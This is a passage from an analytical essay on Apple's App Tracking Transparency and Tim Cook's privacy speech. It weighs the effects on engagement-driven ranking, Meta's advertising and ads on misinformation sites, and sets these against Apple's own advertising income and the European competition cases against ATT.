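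| | Revenue from 30 minutes | Revenue from 40 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ATT, at 1 cent per ad | 30 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| After ATT, at 0.75 cents | 22.5 cents | 30 cents | 7.5 cents |
| After ATT, if the extra minutes raise the price to 0.85 cents | 22.5 cents | 34 cents | 11.5 cents |

The strong reading has its best support in the second row, where the platform gains less from the extra minutes but still gains. The smaller gain could change the platform's decision, because holding attention also costs it money. Angry posts, for example, may drive away some users or put off advertisers. If the change to the ranking costs the platform 8 cents, it was worth making before ATT but no longer is.

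The third row shows how ATT could have the opposite effect. Once the platform can no longer learn about John from the scooter shop, it has to rely more on his behaviour inside the app to predict what he might buy. If ten more minutes of likes and pauses allow the platform to charge 0.85 cents for every advertisement he sees, those minutes are worth more than they were before ATT. These figures are invented, and it would take real data to determine which effect is larger in practice.

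No published study seems to have measured whether ATT changed what any platform promotes. A study could start by comparing iPhone users with Android users, since ATT applies only to Apple's devices. But a platform may train one ranking model on both groups. Any change would then reach Android users too, and the comparison would not show it.

Meta's accounts give a rough idea of how the company adapted. In 2022 its average price per advertisement fell by 16% while the number it showed rose by 18%. In 2023 the price fell by another 9% and the number rose by 28%. Meta seems to have made up for lower prices by showing more advertisements, although advertisers were also cutting their budgets in 2022 and Meta was moving into short videos, where advertisements earned less.

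Meta also relied more on machine learning. In 2022 it introduced Advantage+ shopping campaigns, in which a model largely chooses who sees an advertisement. That July Zuckerberg told analysts that about 15% of the posts in people's Facebook feeds were chosen by AI from accounts they did not follow, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. Competition from TikTok probably explains this better than ATT does. Still, Meta's recommendation models chose more of the feed in the years after ATT, which one would not expect on the strong reading.

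### Advertising on misinformation sites

Advertising technology also supports falsehood outside social media feeds. A website that publishes false stories can offer its ad space through an automated auction, and a company may pay for that space without having chosen the site. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, studied this market between 2019 and 2021. About three-quarters of the misinformation sites in their sample carried advertising. Companies that used automated advertising platforms were about ten times as likely to have ads on such sites as companies that did not. Managers tended to underestimate how often their firm's ads appeared there.

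ATT has little effect on this trade because it governs apps, and people usually read these sites in a web browser. Apple restricts tracking in its own browser, Safari, through separate measures it introduced years earlier. Even if tracking were banned completely, the sites could still sell contextual advertisements.

A ban on tracking might reduce misinformation sites' income, though. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* found that losing tracking hurts publishers with unedited or user-generated content more than those with strong reputations and carefully edited content. The study was not about misinformation sites, and general news publishers were also among those that lost more. The finding still gives the strong reading some support outside social media, because an advertiser that cannot follow a valuable customer to a disreputable site has less reason to pay for space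 there.

### What privacy law could add

Cook also called for legislation, and he cited the GDPR as a success. European law required apps to get consent for most such tracking years before ATT. Yet *Before and after GDPR*, a study of nearly two million Android apps, found only limited change in third-party tracking after the law took effect. Kollnig and colleagues find it worrying that a few changes by Apple seem to have achieved more in apps than years of work by regulators. They blame weak enforcement, which a new law would not necessarily fix.

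Unlike ATT, a law can regulate ranking directly. Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user. John could choose a feed that ignores his past behaviour. But a feed of the most-clicked posts in his country would seem to satisfy that rule, and the vaccine post could still be at the top.

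## Whether Apple's own interest weakens the argument

Zuckerberg criticized ATT the day before Cook's speech, telling analysts that Apple might say it was helping people, "but the moves clearly track their competitive interests". He also accused Apple of using its control of the iPhone to interfere with other companies' apps and favour its own, as Pressman (2021) reported in *Apple CEO defends privacy push after Facebook CEO's complaints*. Facebook was reportedly considering an antitrust lawsuit at the time.

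His complaint can support three objections:

- Cook had a motive to make his claims whether or not they were true.
- ATT favours Apple over the companies it restricts.
- Apple earns money from the kind of business Cook condemned.

Cook's motive does not affect whether his claims are true. If ATT favours Apple, though, it may be an unfair remedy for a real problem. If Apple earns money from the business Cook condemned, it may be failing to meet the standard he set for others.

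### Cook's motive

Apple doesn't hide its commercial interest in privacy. It told Germany's competition authority that ATT helps position it as a provider of strong data protection, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site for advertisers. A company can protect its customers even if it does so to sell phones. Zuckerberg had a commercial interest too, since nearly all of Facebook's revenue came from advertising, and that doesn't make his charge false either.

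A motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose Cook would have given the same speech whether or not ranking for engagement promotes extremism. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the claim is true after hearing him:

odds after = odds before × P(speech if true) / P(speech if false)

If Cook would have made the claim whether or not it was true, his making it does not change the odds that it is true. Apple's interest can therefore make his word worthless as evidence, but it cannot make his word evidence against the claim. The studies of trackers and feeds do not rely on his word.

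Apple's own interest is a better guide to what Cook may have left out than to whether his argument is sound. His figure for trackers came from Android phones, and he did not mention that Apple also sells advertising.

### What Apple counts as tracking

Apple's definition of tracking depends on who owns the data. As AppleWorld.Today (2025) quotes it, an app tracks a user only if it links the user's data with other companies' data for advertising, or shares the user's data with a broker.

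The scooter advertisement meets this definition because the game and the shop belong to different companies. Suppose John searches the App Store for a drawing game, and Apple uses his past downloads to choose the advertisement above the results. Apple owns both the store and the advertising service, so it has not combined data across companies and does not have to show the ATT prompt. When it does ask permission, it uses a separate prompt about personalized ads. Apple states in its advertising privacy notice that it sorts people into groups of at least 5,000 and does not target individuals.

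Apple told Reuters in September 2026 that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). This is true, since Facebook can also choose advertisements using what a user does on Facebook without showing the ATT prompt, and Apple would have to show it if it combined its data with another company's. But Apple wrote the rule and also runs the App Store, so its own data include much of what people download and buy from its competitors. The same rule hurts the developer of a single small game far more than Apple, because that developer has almost no comparable data.

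The distinction is still reasonable. John knows he is dealing with Apple when he opens the App Store, but he does not know that the scooter shop reports his purchase to an advertising company. Cook's tracking claim was about hidden transfers like this.

ATT could also benefit Apple by leading developers to charge users instead of relying on advertising. Apple often takes a commission when people pay for an app or for something inside it, but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. Few developers seem to have introduced upfront prices in response. PPC Land describes a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which found that ATT raised the likelihood of an app having an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, compared with apps on Google's store. ATT may have had more effect on subscriptions and in-app purchases. According to Hausfeld's *Apple Faces £2 Billion Legal Action*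 (2026), a statement by lawyers who are suing Apple, the CMA found that some businesses had shifted towards them to survive.

### The competition cases

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for the way it ran ATT between April 2021 and July 2023. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted the rule's aim but objected to how Apple had carried it out. The consent that ATT collects is not valid under French data protection law, so publishers also had to show their own consent request. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, while one refusal was enough to prevent it. Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent until iOS 15, and since then has asked them only once.

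The authority found that small publishers suffered most, because they have little data of their own. One firm told it that Meta and Google could still track what people did after seeing an advertisement. This is awkward for Cook, whose criticism was plainly aimed at companies like Facebook.

Apple's appeal was still pending in January 2026. The authority had not ordered any particular change to ATT, and Apple had made none by September 2025, according to the French trade bodies that brought the complaint. They asked a Paris judge to suspend ATT, but the judge refused in January 2026, doubting that ATT still existed in the form the authority had condemned. Alliance Digitale, GESTE, SRI and UDECAM's *Apple ATT* (2026) called the refusal a missed opportunity. Apple welcomed the ruling, according to MacRumors's *Apple Can Still Offer a Key iPhone Privacy Feature in France* (2026). Godard's *Le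 Figaro et L'Équipe réclament 70 millions d'euros à Apple* (2026) reports that two French newspapers have since claimed €70 million in damages from Apple.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request for consent. *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro* (AGCM, 2025) argues that Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers ask once. According to a summary by the law firm Portolano, *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, the authority also found that ATT gave Apple's own advertising services an advantage over those of other developers, which is closer to Zuckerberg's charge. The authority ordered Apple to end the practices immediately, and Apple said it would appeal, as Ferrari and Hirst (2025) reported in *Apple fined €98m in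 Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt ended its case in August 2026 with binding commitments from Apple instead of a fine. It had concluded provisionally that the ATT prompt steered people towards refusing, while Apple's prompt for its own advertising steered them towards agreeing. Apple rejected that assessment but agreed to change both prompts. PPC Land gives the main terms:

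- The warning hand and the word "tracking" will disappear from the ATT prompt, and the wording and order of the options will be closer to those in Apple's own prompt.
- Publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two.
- Publishers may combine their legal consent request with the ATT prompt, so that one answer settles both.
- An independent trustee will monitor Apple's compliance for seven years.

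Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so the deadline is around mid-December 2026. The commitments bind Apple only in Germany, although Reuters reported in *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple said it still considered the old prompt clear and effective.

The Bundeskartellamt also held that even a company with Apple's market power may protect its users' privacy beyond what the law requires, provided it does not put competitors at a disadvantage (Dachwitz, 2026, *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*). ATT can therefore be a legitimate rule even though Apple profits from it.

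Poland's competition authority accepted similar commitments on 19 October 2026, including neutral notices for both Apple's and other developers' apps, and a liaison officer to handle publishers' complaints. Apple has two months to comply once the decision is final, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). Romania's authority opened an investigation in 2023. Hausfeld reports that the authority is open to similar remedies but is also considering a fine.

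In Britain, a company run by Ann Pope, who used to lead the CMA's antitrust work, filed a £2 billion claim against Apple over App Tracking Transparency in September 2026. The claim is on behalf of all eligible app developers who don't opt out. The Competition Appeal Tribunal must certify the claim before it can proceed, and Apple will oppose certification, as The Next Web notes in *Apple faces a £2bn UK claim over App Tracking Transparency*.

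These cases make it hard to defend ATT as even-handed. They are weaker evidence that Apple designed it to harm competitors, because the authorities mostly examined its terms and effects and did not need to establish a motive. The French, Italian and German authorities did not object in principle to apps having to ask before tracking someone.

### Fair to competitors, or good for users

The advertising industry thinks the German changes do too little. ZAW, a federation of German advertising associations that helped bring the complaint, argues in *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (ZAW, 2026) that many publishers will still have to show two prompts and that the commitments don't stop Apple from using some data without asking. It also calls the outcome a clear finding that Apple broke the law, but the case closed without a formal finding of infringement.

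ZAW's more basic complaint is that a powerful platform should not be allowed to impose stricter privacy rules than the law does. If the Bundeskartellamt had agreed, Apple could not have kept ATT in anything like its present form, and people who wanted more protection would have had to wait for new legislation. The principle would protect publishers from Apple but leave users who would rather not be tracked with less protection.

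Markus Reuter, a journalist at the digital rights site Netzpolitik, has the opposite worry. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026), he agrees that the authority was right to stop Apple from favouring its own advertising. But he thinks long explanations and extra windows will wear people down until they agree, as cookie banners do. He also objects to letting apps ask again after a year. According to PPC Land, this applies where the user has already agreed to the publisher's separate consent request.

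The president of the Bundeskartellamt, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was a free and informed choice, not more consent. The old prompt pushed people towards refusing, and a longer explanation could help someone who wants to know how a newspaper pays its reporters. But few people will read a 4,000-character explanation before opening an app, and publishers will write it to persuade them to consent. Reuter's worry seems justified, though nobody can measure the effect until the new prompts have been in use for a while.

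France's data protection authority had told the competition authority that slight changes to ATT would remove the double request and keep the protection for users. The protections it thought worth keeping included a refusal as simple as acceptance and the mention of tracking. The German commitments remove the word "tracking". Apple could have stopped favouring itself without making the warning about other companies so much milder, for instance by making its own prompt equally blunt.

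### Apple's income from advertising

Apple does not publish a separate figure for advertising revenue. Its accounts include advertising in services, which brought in about $109 billion in its 2025 financial year, and the advertising category covers both the ads Apple sells and licensing payments from other companies. Apple told the European Commission in late 2025 that its advertising service had passed the thresholds at which the EU can regulate a platform as a "gatekeeper". In February 2026, the Commission decided not to regulate it as one, partly because the service was still a small part of European online advertising.

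The money Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari is a bigger problem for Cook's argument. According to documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google, the payment was $20 billion for 2022, nearly double the amount for 2020, the year before the speech. Three days of payments at the 2022 rate would about equal Apple's French fine. A witness for Google disclosed at the trial that Apple receives 36% of Google's revenue from search advertising in Safari.

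In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through deals of this kind. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals but allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, and that December he limited default agreements to one year. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

Cook had answered the charge of inconsistency in a television interview with Axios in November 2018. He conceded that the arrangement was not perfect, but said he thought Google's search engine was the best and pointed to the private browsing and limits on tracking that Apple had built into Safari. These are fair reasons for making Google the default, but they don't explain why Apple should take a share of the advertising revenue. If Google is the best choice for users, Apple could offer it without charging Google.

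Apple's defenders can reply that search is a poor example of what Cook condemned. A search advertisement depends largely on the words someone has just typed, so Google can sell it without a detailed profile. A search engine also doesn't need to keep people scrolling, since they usually leave once they find what they want. But Google also collects vast amounts of personal data and sells targeted advertising across other companies' sites, so Cook's remarks about data fit it well. Apple limits some of this tracking in Safari while receiving billions from Google's advertising there.

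Apple also has a direct stake in social media advertising. In October 2022 it changed its App Store rules so that people who pay to "boost" a post inside a social media app must use Apple's payment system, which takes a commission of up to 30%. Someone who used Facebook's iPhone app to pay for more people to see a misleading post about vaccines would also be paying Apple. Apple probably earns little from this, but the business is very similar to the one Cook criticized.

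### The same speech from another company

If the head of a company that makes only headphones had given the speech, the tracking claim would still stand, because the evidence for it comes from the CMA and from researchers who recorded what apps send. The claims about incentives, amplification and harm would be no stronger or weaker. The call for privacy laws would also stand, and might well sound more convincing from a company with less to gain.

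If a headphone maker had given the speech, the praise for ATT would need revising. The company could still say that people deserve a say over tracking, but it would have no reason to claim that Apple's version might "make things better for everybody" without mentioning small publishers. It could hardly present Apple as the alternative to companies that exploit personal data without mentioning Google's payments to Apple.

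But a headphone maker could not have introduced ATT. Apple could impose the rule on every iPhone app within months because it controls both the operating system and the App Store, and that control also allows it to favour itself. A privacy law, if regulators enforced it, could apply the same rule to Apple's advertising as to everyone else's, which is a good reason to prefer the legal half of Cook's remedy.
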